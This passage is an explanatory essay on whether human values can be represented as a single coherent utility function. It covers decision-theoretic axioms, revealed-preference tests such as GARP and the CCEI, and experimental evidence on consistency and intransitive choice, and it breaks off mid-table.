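# Do humans have utility functions? Whether human values can be represented as one coherent utility function

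## What does it mean to say that a person has a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers, savers and investors, usually assuming that each person chooses the available option with the highest number. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice, use them to define what makes preferences coherent. Neither group has to assume that people have these numbers in their heads. Some utility function matches a person's preferences if, and only if, those preferences fit together in certain ways.

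Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a person's preferences are consistent with one another. The dispute matters in moral philosophy as well as in the social sciences, because some philosophers hold that a person's good consists in getting what they prefer, and that view is hard to apply to someone whose preferences conflict.

### Rankings and numbers

A utility function is based on a person's comparisons between options. Given two options, a person may prefer one, prefer the other, or be indifferent, meaning they regard the two as equally good. All these pairwise rankings together are the person's preference relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, unlike calling something "good" or "desired", and subjective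 because it belongs to somebody, unlike the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. Preferences need not be selfish under this definition, since a person can have preferences about famines abroad as well as about what they eat for dessert.

The two main conditions for having a utility function are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options as better, worse or equally good. Transitivity means that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The same holds when "prefers" is replaced with "finds at least as good as".

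A person choosing a holiday might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. Numbering the cities from least to most preferred gives a utility function, with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 2 and Cardiff at 3, because the preferred city in every pair has the higher number. If the person instead preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff but kept the other two preferences, no utility function could represent all three preferences. Cardiff's number would have to be higher than Bangkok's, and Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's, so Cardiff's would be higher than Amsterdam's, but the preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff requires the opposite.

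A missing comparison rules out a utility function just as circular preferences do. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a utility function always implies a ranking or a tie. If a person has no view about Bangkok against Cardiff, and is not indifferent either, any numbers assigned to the two cities will imply an opinion the person doesn't have.

For a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as unsurprising, since options can be put in order if the preferences over them have no loops or gaps. Infinite sets are harder, and economists need them because quantities of bread or petrol vary smoothly. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved the standard result for such cases, which is that complete, transitive and continuous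 preferences over baskets of goods can be represented by a continuous utility function. Preferences are continuous if, whenever a person prefers one basket to another, a small enough change to either basket doesn't alter that preference. The extra condition is needed because some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function, such as one that compares baskets by the first good and uses the second only to break ties.

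A function represents a person's preferences when its numbers reproduce them in this way. It describes how the person ranks the options but not how they arrived at that ranking.

The numbers in the holiday example are ordinal utilities, which record only the order of the person's preferences. Any numbers that keep the order would represent the same person equally well, including Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 1,000, so the gap between 2 and 1,000 doesn't show a strong preference for Cardiff. Averaging ordinal utilities is meaningless for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even-chance gambles, one over outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and the other over outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the top outcome's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the order of the four outcomes but raises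 the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

### Gambles and strengths of preference

To get numbers that measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, we have to ask about more than guaranteed outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed asking about lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities.

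The traveller who ranks Cardiff first and Amsterdam last now has a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller takes the lottery if the chance of Cardiff is very high, and Bangkok if it is very low. If the two options are equally attractive when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Another traveller might find them equally attractive when the chance of Cardiff is only one in ten. That traveller evidently thinks Bangkok is little better than Amsterdam, and Bangkok gets 0.1.

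This procedure takes for granted that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify that assumption. Their theorem rests on four axioms about preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, as better, worse or equally good.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers one lottery to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third.
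- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, there is some probability at which a lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the person prefers.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that even the smallest chance of them isn't worth taking for a modest gain. Many people feel they would never risk death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so would accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car for that amount.

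To illustrate independence, suppose again that the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and imagine two coin tosses. Tails means a week at home in both. Heads means a trip to Cardiff in the first and a trip to Bangkok in the second. Independence requires the traveller to prefer the first toss. The reasoning is that the coin lands only one way, so the traveller never gets both the trip and the week at home, and the week at home should not affect how good the trip is. Most rival theories of risky choice drop or weaken this axiom and keep more of the others.

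The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

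The axioms determine which of two gambles the traveller must prefer. Gamble G is an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Gamble H is a 40 percent chance of Cardiff and a 60 percent chance of Amsterdam. The traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 75 percent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so by independence that lottery can replace Bangkok in G without making G better or worse. G then offers Cardiff with a probability of half of 75 percent, or 37.5 percent, and Amsterdam otherwise. (This step also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities.) H offers Cardiff with a probability of 40 percent, so the traveller must prefer H. The formula gives the same answer, since EU(G) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375 and EU(H) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The general proof likewise reduces every lottery to some chance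 of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise.

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, so G comes to 2.5 and H to 2.6, and H still scores higher. With expected-utility numbers, we can choose only the zero point and the size of the unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Comparisons between gaps stay the same when the scale changes, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. But it is meaningless to say that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam, because that ratio holds only on the second scale. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers could give identical answers even if one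 loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

The theorem allows for caution about money, because expected utility is different from expected money. Someone with savings of $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20 percent chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. If having nothing has a utility of 0 and having $10,000 has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2, so the refusal shows only that $1,000 has a utility of at least 0.2 for that person.

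The method measures the strength of a person's preferences by their willingness to take risks. One traveller might demand a 75 percent chance of Cardiff because Bangkok is nearly as nice, and another because they dislike gambling with holidays in itself. The method assigns Bangkok a utility of 0.75 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several critics object to standard theory because it does not separate a person's attitude to risk from their attitude to amounts of a good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate.

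### From pleasure to choice

Utility originally meant something more substantial. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, understood it in terms of pleasure and pain, and economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure. On this view, a person preferred one thing to another because it had more utility, meaning that it gave them more pleasure.

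The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto reversed this in the early 1900s. He argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. Preference became the basic notion, and utility became a way of representing it. In 1934 the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for removing measurable utility from economics altogether. They still treated preferences as mental evaluations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and people acted on those evaluations. When von Neumann and Morgenstern brought magnitudes back ten years later, they built them out of preferences over lotteries, so the new utility was different from Bentham's even where the two looked the same in writing.

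In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without the mental evaluations too and work only from observable choices. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chose when other options were available. Someone who could have afforded the pear but bought the apple has revealed a preference for the apple. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable restrictions on choices yield the same consequences for consumer demand as ordinal utility theory. According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), a programme meant to eliminate utility ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choice data.

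Beck distinguishes this research programme from two philosophical theses with the same name: that economists should use only choices as evidence, and that preferences, at least in economics, are just patterns of choice. A person can use the programme's tools while rejecting both theses.

### Three claims under one name

"People have utility functions" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often switch between them. The descriptive claim is that some utility function fits the choices a person makes. The mechanistic claim is that something in the person works out a utility for each option and picks the option with the highest. The reflective claim is that if the person thought matters through, their values would fit a single utility function, whether or not their current choices do.

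The description claim can be true even if the mechanism claim is false. A shopper who always buys the cheapest loaf makes choices that fit a utility function falling with price, but only has to compare prices to do so. Conversely, a brain might compute a value for every option and still produce inconsistent choices because the person was distracted or their hand slipped. The claim about reflection is independent of both, since people can regret a regular habit.

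Economists and philosophers have mostly debated positions between treating a utility function as a description of behaviour and treating it as the mechanism that produces behaviour. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) contrast the view that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe behaviour with the view that they are real mental states, as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot see directly. Their example is Franz, who walks to Starbucks for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes there is some at Starbucks and none in the office. They defend the realist view. They argue that even if choices were the only evidence economists had, economic theories would not have to be only about choices, just as archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how ancient people lived.

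Dietrich and List's realism is much weaker than the mechanism claim, however. They reject the idea that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states, and someone can believe that Franz really prefers coffee without believing that any circuit in his brain assigns it a number. So evidence that preferences are psychologically real would not settle whether anyone computes a utility.

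The three claims concern different things, so it helps to distinguish choices, preferences and values. A choice is an act, and a preference is a comparative judgment that may lead to it. For the claim about reflection, values are the considerations a person would endorse on reflection as reasons for preferring one thing to another. For example, a person may choose steak for dinner and prefer it to lentils that evening, but still believe they ought to stop eating meat.

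Beck gives two reasons to distinguish preferences from choices. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's next meal badly, and avoiding that error requires knowing what Sam believed. The second is that economists cite preferences as causes of choices, and nothing causes itself. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she chose it". Defenders of revealed preference have replies to both points, and Beck's paper responds to a recent revival of the view, but the wasabi case is a difficult problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour in new situations.

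Completeness is a much stronger assumption if preferences are judgments than if they are choices. A person who has to choose will choose something, so completeness holds automatically for choices, but it is often doubtful that a person has a judgment about every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments, and many of them deny that rationality requires a complete set. The usual substitute, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is a requirement that the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity or any other condition of rationality.

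The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that have exactly one resolution, typically because the person has not yet thought hard enough or learned enough, from gaps that have several. If all of someone's gaps had exactly one resolution, reflection would uncover a ranking that was already there. If some gaps have several, reflection might end in any of several complete rankings, and it would be premature to speak of *the* utility function behind that person's values. Some gaps may have no resolution at all.

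### Changed answers and the same outcome

People may answer the same question differently when asked twice, which complicates any test of these claims. Such variation is called random choice, a term also used for models that treat choice as probabilistic. A changed answer doesn't necessarily show incoherence, even on the strictest theory, because a person who is indifferent between two options can choose either one each time. Tastes also change between occasions, and people misread questions, get bored and press the wrong key.

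Models of random choice keep the utility function but assume only that a person chooses the option with higher utility more often, and that this tendency grows with the difference in utility. Debreu proved a theorem for this case too, in 1960. If the frequencies with which a person chooses each option over each other one are orderly enough, there is a utility function for which larger differences in utility correspond to more lopsided frequencies. Strength of preference can then be inferred from how consistently the person chooses one option over another, without using lotteries.

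Under such a model, a person with a utility function can still give inconsistent answers. In a common version, the better option wins about 73 percent of the time when the utility gap is 1, and about 88 percent when it is 2. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and we ask the traveller about each pair once, with each answer independent of the others, the three answers will form a circle about 13 percent of the time. Those answers would seem to show that the traveller has no utility function, even though the model assumes one.

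One changed answer or one circle of choices therefore doesn't refute the model. A pattern that persists over many repetitions would count against it, such as a person usually choosing Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff. But if someone keeps switching between options that are not equally good, no utility function fits every choice they make, so the description claim can only be true of their tendencies.

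Another difficulty, which repetition does not solve, is deciding what counts as the same outcome. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in a case that Beck discusses, describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next day because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. Her preference has reversed if the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", but a single utility function can cover both choices if the outcomes are "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". Every test of coherence therefore depends on an outcome description, a rule for what counts as the same outcome. The rule must come from something other than the choices, because with a fine enough description any two choices concern different outcomes and no behaviour can be inconsistent.

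## Do people choose consistently when prices and budgets change?

Researchers can directly test whether some utility function fits a person's choices by giving them a budget to spend on two goods and recording what they buy at different prices. The researchers define outcomes in advance by the quantity of each good, so two apples and four oranges count as the same outcome whatever they cost. They don't have to guess how much the person likes apples, because the test covers every utility function on which more is better.

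### The rule that budget choices must satisfy

Suppose apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. The shopper could have bought 4 apples and 2 oranges for 8, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. If the shopper always likes having more, the preference must be strict, because the 2 left over from the budget would have bought extra fruit. The next week apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1. The shopper again spends 10 but now buys 4 apples and 2 oranges, although the first basket would have cost only 8.

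| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 oranges | Cost of 4 apples and 2 oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apples 1, oranges 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Week 2 (apples 2, oranges 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

No utility function on which more is better can fit both purchases, because each basket would need a higher number than the other.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. A basket x is directly revealed preferred to a basket y if the person bought x when y cost no more. In symbols, p·x ≥ p·y, where p stands for the prices at the time and p·x for the total cost of x at those prices. A preference can also be revealed through a chain of purchases. If one purchase reveals x preferred to y and another reveals y preferred to z, then x is revealed preferred to z, even if the person never had to choose between x and z. GARP requires that if x is revealed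 preferred to z, directly or through a chain, the person never bought z when x was strictly cheaper. GARP tests transitivity through these chains, but it doesn't really test completeness, which holds automatically for choices.

Anyone who maximises a utility function on which more is better will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite list of budget choices satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing utility function gives each chosen basket at least as high a number as any other basket the person could have afforded at the time. Without the condition that more is better, the theorem would be trivial, because a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any choices.

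Afriat's theorem establishes only an ordinal utility function. When the goods are gambles, choices can satisfy GARP and still violate the independence axiom, so expected utility requires a separate, stricter test.

### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase is enough to fail it, so economists also measure how far a set of choices falls short. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1972. Ordinarily, x counts as revealed preferred to y if y cost no more than x when the person chose x. The CCEI uses a stricter rule, under which y must have cost no more than some fraction e of what the person spent, so that e(p·x) ≥ p·y. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and with them the conflicts they create. The CCEI is the highest value of e at which no violation remains.

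In the fruit example, each week the shopper spent 10 and passed over a basket costing 8. Both strict preferences hold as long as 10e is greater than 8, that is, when e is above 0.8. At 0.8, the reduced budget of 8 exactly covers the other basket, so neither preference is strict and the conflict disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. One could say the shopper behaved like someone with a utility function who wasted up to 20 percent of the budget.

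Another measure, the money pump index, is the share of the shopper's spending that a trader could take as profit by exploiting their inconsistent choices. The trader buys 4 apples and 2 oranges at the first week's prices for 8 and sells them to the shopper at the second week's prices for 10. The trader also buys 2 apples and 4 oranges at the second week's prices for 8 and sells them at the first week's prices for 10. The profit is 4 on total spending of 20, or 20 percent. If the shopper had swapped the two weeks' purchases, they would have got the same fruit for 16. Philosophers use trades like these to argue that incoherent preferences are irrational, but here the profit only measures how inconsistent the shopper's choices are.

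The two measures agree in this example but can differ over longer lists of choices, because the worst conflict alone can determine the CCEI. If the shopper made 23 more purchases that caused no conflicts, the CCEI would still be 0.8.

Neither index can distinguish mistakes from changes of taste. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, illustrate this with a pair of conflicting purchases much like the ones above. The purchases fit a buyer with steady tastes who spent badly, but they also fit one who spent perfectly both times and whose tastes changed in between. Crawford and Pless prefer to measure waste because costs, unlike tastes, can be observed.

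### How often would random choosers pass?

Passing GARP means little if almost anyone would pass. If a shopper's budget rises while prices stay the same, no violation is possible, because the basket bought with the larger budget was not affordable with the smaller one. Violations are possible only when budget lines cross, and even then they may be rare. Suppose a shopper in the fruit example picks a random point on each week's budget line. The two choices conflict only if the shopper buys fewer than 3⅓ apples in the first week and fewer than 3⅓ oranges in the second. Each quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, so each condition has a one in three chance of being met. Both are met one time in nine, so a shopper choosing at random would pass eight times out of nine.

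The power of the test is its ability to detect such people. Adding budgets increases its power because each new choice can conflict with any earlier one. Two choices form one pair that could conflict, while 25 choices form 300.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, the economists Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) presented 25 budgets to each of 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each budget appeared on a screen as a line, and each position on the line was a way of dividing points between two accounts. A computer drew the lines at random, so points were sometimes cheaper in one account and sometimes in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts, with an equal chance for each account, and the participant received €0.25 for every point in it. Dividing the points equally guaranteed a payment, while favouring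 the cheaper account raised the average payment but made it riskier.

The mean CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a participant's violations. Only 22.8 percent of participants had no violations. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random from the same kind of budgets. None of them passed GARP, and their mean score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 percent of the simulated ones, so most participants were clearly not choosing at random.

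The same method produced higher scores in an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley. Their mean was 0.954 even though they faced 50 budgets, which makes the test harder. Differences between groups within the Dutch sample were modest. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and low earners scored about 3 points lower than high earners.

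### Consistent choices that nobody would want

A participant who put every point into the blue account in every round would get a CCEI of 1, because their choices maximise a utility function equal to the number of blue points, and GARP does not restrict what a person may care about. But this is a poor way to choose. If the budget allows 50 points in the blue account or 100 in the red, blue gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, and red gives an even chance of 100 points or nothing. Red is better however cautious a person is, because it is at least as likely to reach any given amount and more likely to reach amounts above 50. Economists say that red stochastically dominates blue.

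Only 29 of the 1,182 participants put everything into the same account nearly every time, but many others made less extreme choices of the same kind. To detect these, Choi and colleagues created a mirror image of each participant's 25 choices, swapping the prices and quantities of the two accounts, and scored all 50 choices together. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay out, someone who cares only about money and probabilities should be equally willing to make the mirrored choices.

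The fruit example shows how this works if we treat the apples and oranges as points in two accounts. The second week's purchase is the mirror image of the first. Someone who made only the first choice would pass GARP, but would fail once the researchers added its mirror image, because they had put 4 points into the more expensive account and 2 into the cheaper one.

With the mirror images included, the mean score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The lower score also assumes that 50 points from the blue account are the same outcome as 50 from the red. This seems safe here, since hardly anyone can have a reason to care about the colour of an account. So 0.881 measures how well the choices fit some utility function, and 0.733 measures how well they fit one that a person spending money under these conditions might plausibly have.

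### Consistency and wealth

Choi and colleagues used the panel's records of household wealth to test whether their score captured a general ability to make good decisions. In their main analysis of 517 households, an increase of one standard deviation in the score of whoever ran the household's finances was associated with 18 percent more wealth, holding income, education, occupation, age and family structure constant. The figure ranged from 15 to 19 percent across the main variants of this analysis. It changed little when they also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

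It is impressive that a link based on only 25 online decisions survives so many controls, but it is still an imprecise correlation. When Choi and colleagues replaced the CCEI with a related index, the link was significant only at the 10 percent level. The data also can't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. Patient, careful people may both take more care with an online task and keep better track of their money, and a ten-item questionnaire on conscientiousness would capture only part of that.

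### Giving and growing up

GARP doesn't assume that people are selfish, so economists can apply it to generosity. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked whether concern for other people could fit a well-behaved preference ordering. They used a modified dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. The experimenter varies the price of giving, so a token passed to the other person may be worth more or less than a token kept. They found that over 98 percent of their subjects made consistent choices, so giving money away doesn't count against having a utility function. This figure isn't comparable to the 22.8 percent of Dutch adults without violations, however, because pass rates depend on how many budgets people face, how those budgets cross and how much error the researchers allow.

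Children are fairly consistent too. Berry, Harbaugh and Krause (2001), in *Garp for kids*, compared choices by 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and college undergraduates. Even the 7-year-olds were considerably more consistent than random choosers would be. The 11-year-olds did better still, and the undergraduates did no better than the 11-year-olds. Consistency was not correlated with mathematical ability, so the children probably didn't rely on arithmetic. Berry and colleagues concluded that the ability to choose consistently is not innate but develops quickly. Their result could also mean that GARP is easy to satisfy, since a typical 11-year-old does as well as an undergraduate.

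### The same people at the supermarket

If consistency were a general ability, people who scored well in an experiment should also score well when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. In the experiment, the customers made 22 choices between two accounts, much as the Dutch participants had. To measure consistency in shopping, the researchers used two years of the customers' purchase records and treated each month's meat and vegetable purchases as one budget choice.

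The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the correlation between a person's two scores was −0.011, so how consistent somebody was in one setting did not help predict how consistent they were in the other. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

The similar averages are also misleading. A score of about 0.94 was good evidence of consistency in the experiment but weak evidence in the supermarket, where random choices from the shoppers' monthly budgets scored 0.847 on average, compared with 0.635 for random choices from the experiment's budgets. Chen and colleagues also tested each person individually, shuffling their spending patterns across their own budgets thousands of times and checking how often the shuffled choices scored higher than the real ones. By the usual 5 percent standard, 77 percent of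 people were distinguishable from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23 percent were in the supermarket.

Dividing money between risky accounts is very different from buying vegetables, so the type of decision might explain the missing correlation. A second experiment, with 302 other customers, tested this by giving each person three tasks on similar screens: dividing tokens between two risky accounts, dividing tokens with a stranger, and dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Consistency scores were somewhat correlated across the tasks, at 0.41 between risk and giving, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between giving and food. People seem to carry some of their consistency from one task to another when the setting stays the same. Most of these customers shopped too rarely for a reliable supermarket score, so the researchers could not compare food choices on a screen with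 food choices in a shop.

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Shoppers never see their "budget" for meat and vegetables, which the researchers had to reconstruct from average prices, so some of the inconsistency may be measurement error. Shoppers' tastes also varied with circumstances, differing between spring and autumn, between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price goods. In the experiment, people improved with practice and often relied on simple rules. Those who tended to pick options near the middle in the risk task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the giving task (45 percent against 20 percent), so a shared habit may account for part of the correlation. The researchers suggest that consistency is a set of skills, and that people use their ability to solve unfamiliar problems in the experiment and their accumulated experience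 in the supermarket. In line with this, people who shopped more often had higher supermarket scores but not significantly higher experimental ones.

The explanation in terms of several skills is plausible, but noise could account for much of the result. The correlation between shoppers' supermarket scores for 2018 and 2019 and their scores for 2020 and 2021 was only 0.11. A measure that changes so much from one period to the next could hardly correlate strongly with anything else, even if a general ability existed. The study does undermine the practice of treating one CCEI from one task as a measure of how well a person makes decisions in general.

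### When the data get finer

Supermarket scores also depend heavily on how researchers add up the purchases. Two earlier studies of American households grouped scanned purchases by month and reported average scores of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless used the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households, product by product, and found an average of 0.508. They conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets.

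Part of the gap comes from statistical power. The Danish data had about 129 shopping days per household, against 24 or 26 months in the earlier studies, and monthly totals can hide conflicts between individual purchases. But testing daily purchases requires knowing what one day's basket would have cost on another day, and because households buy only a few products a day, about 98 percent of the prices needed were missing. Crawford and Pless filled the gaps by drawing at random from other prices recorded for the same product, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. Some of the conflicts may therefore depend on prices that were never available to the household. Their model also treats each day as a separate choice with the same preferences, but a household that stocked up on coffee yesterday has less use for it today.

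Crawford and Pless reply that if the scores were merely an artefact of daily data, they would not vary with people's states of mind. In their data, households that reported more stress and more worry about money had higher scores, which suggests the index picks up something real about households. But the figure of 0.508 is better read as a warning about how much a score can change with the time period, the list of goods and the treatment of missing prices than as proof that households wasted half their money.

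### What a score near 0.9 supports

A score near 0.9 can be interpreted only by comparing it with how random choosers would score. In the Dutch experiment, it is well above the random average of 0.659, which supports the view that a typical participant had a fairly stable way of trading one account against the other but made some mistakes in applying it. Models in which choices are partly random predict this pattern, so a score below 1 does not rule out a utility function that describes a person's tendencies.

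A high score also doesn't show how the person decided. Someone who always puts equal numbers of points into the two accounts will pass GARP perfectly, and so would someone with an extreme dislike of risk who carefully compared every option. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a simple rule to handle a complicated problem, and that the preferences inferred from their choices may then differ from their true preferences.

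A bigger limitation is that these scores measure consistency within one task, not across all of a person's choices. The shopper in the fruit example scores 1 for each week separately but 0.8 for both weeks together. Similarly, a person could score 1 with risky accounts and 1 with groceries without any single utility function covering both. The Chinese study found no correlation between people's consistency in the two settings, but this doesn't settle whether such a function exists, because the correlation is about how consistent people were, not what they preferred.

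Chen and colleagues checked whether one function could describe supermarket purchases both with and without discounts. Shoppers scored 0.932 on average for both discounted and full-price goods. Combining the two sets of purchases lowered the score by 0.033, but combining two random halves of the same purchases lowered it by 0.030, because there were more choices that could conflict. The difference of 0.003 was statistically significant but tiny, which supports a single function for meat and vegetable purchases.

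Even this result assumes that how a person trades meat against vegetables does not depend on the rest of their spending, which the study could not test. Crawford and Pless point out that choices within a small group of goods can pass GARP while the person's choices over all goods fail it. Someone might divide both a food budget and a savings budget consistently every month and still make conflicting choices when food and savings compete for the same money.

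## Do people's preferences run in circles?

Budget choices can reveal a cycle only when the budgets cross in the right places. A more direct test is to offer people two options at a time, repeat every pair many times, and check whether their most frequent choices form a cycle. Each pair has to be repeated because random choice can produce a cycle by accident, as it sometimes would for the traveller choosing between three cities.

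### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce circular preferences. He designed five gambles that each offered a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
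| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance otherwise.

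Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by 2/24 or less, and the gamble with the better chance otherwise. The chances of neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24, so this person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the chances of a and e differ by 4/24, so the person prefers e to a. No utility function can represent these circular preferences. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

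He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates to find people who might use the rule. He kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning between a and e. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in total, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their earlier answers.

Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities called weak stochastic transitivity. If the probability of choosing x over y and the probability of choosing y over z are both at least ½, the probability of choosing x over z must be at least ½ too. Six of the eight participants violated this condition, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in Tversky's test. The first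 participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

In an interview with Tversky afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether the rule could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

These figures don't measure how common cycles are in general, since Tversky chose both the gambles and the participants to produce cycles. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 met his selection criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the difference in the chance of winning between one gamble and the next.

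### Cycles without ignoring anything

People can also have cyclic preferences while taking every difference into account. Tversky considered someone who compares two options one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference counts for or against an option, and adds up the results. This person prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0

Here uᵢ is the value of attribute i, and the function φᵢ converts a difference in uᵢ into an advantage or disadvantage. If every advantage or disadvantage is proportional to the difference, the sum equals a total score for x minus a total score for y, and those scores form a utility function. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the method always gives transitive preferences. With two attributes, the functions can be curved, but they must have the same curve apart from a change of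 scale.

His everyday example is a customer who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The customer adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each extra seems cheap next to the price of the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the customer decides the extras are not worth $504 and would rather have the simplest car.

### When majority choices mislead

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even if every choice comes from a transitive ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a doctoral student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different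 building on each of the three days they meet.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
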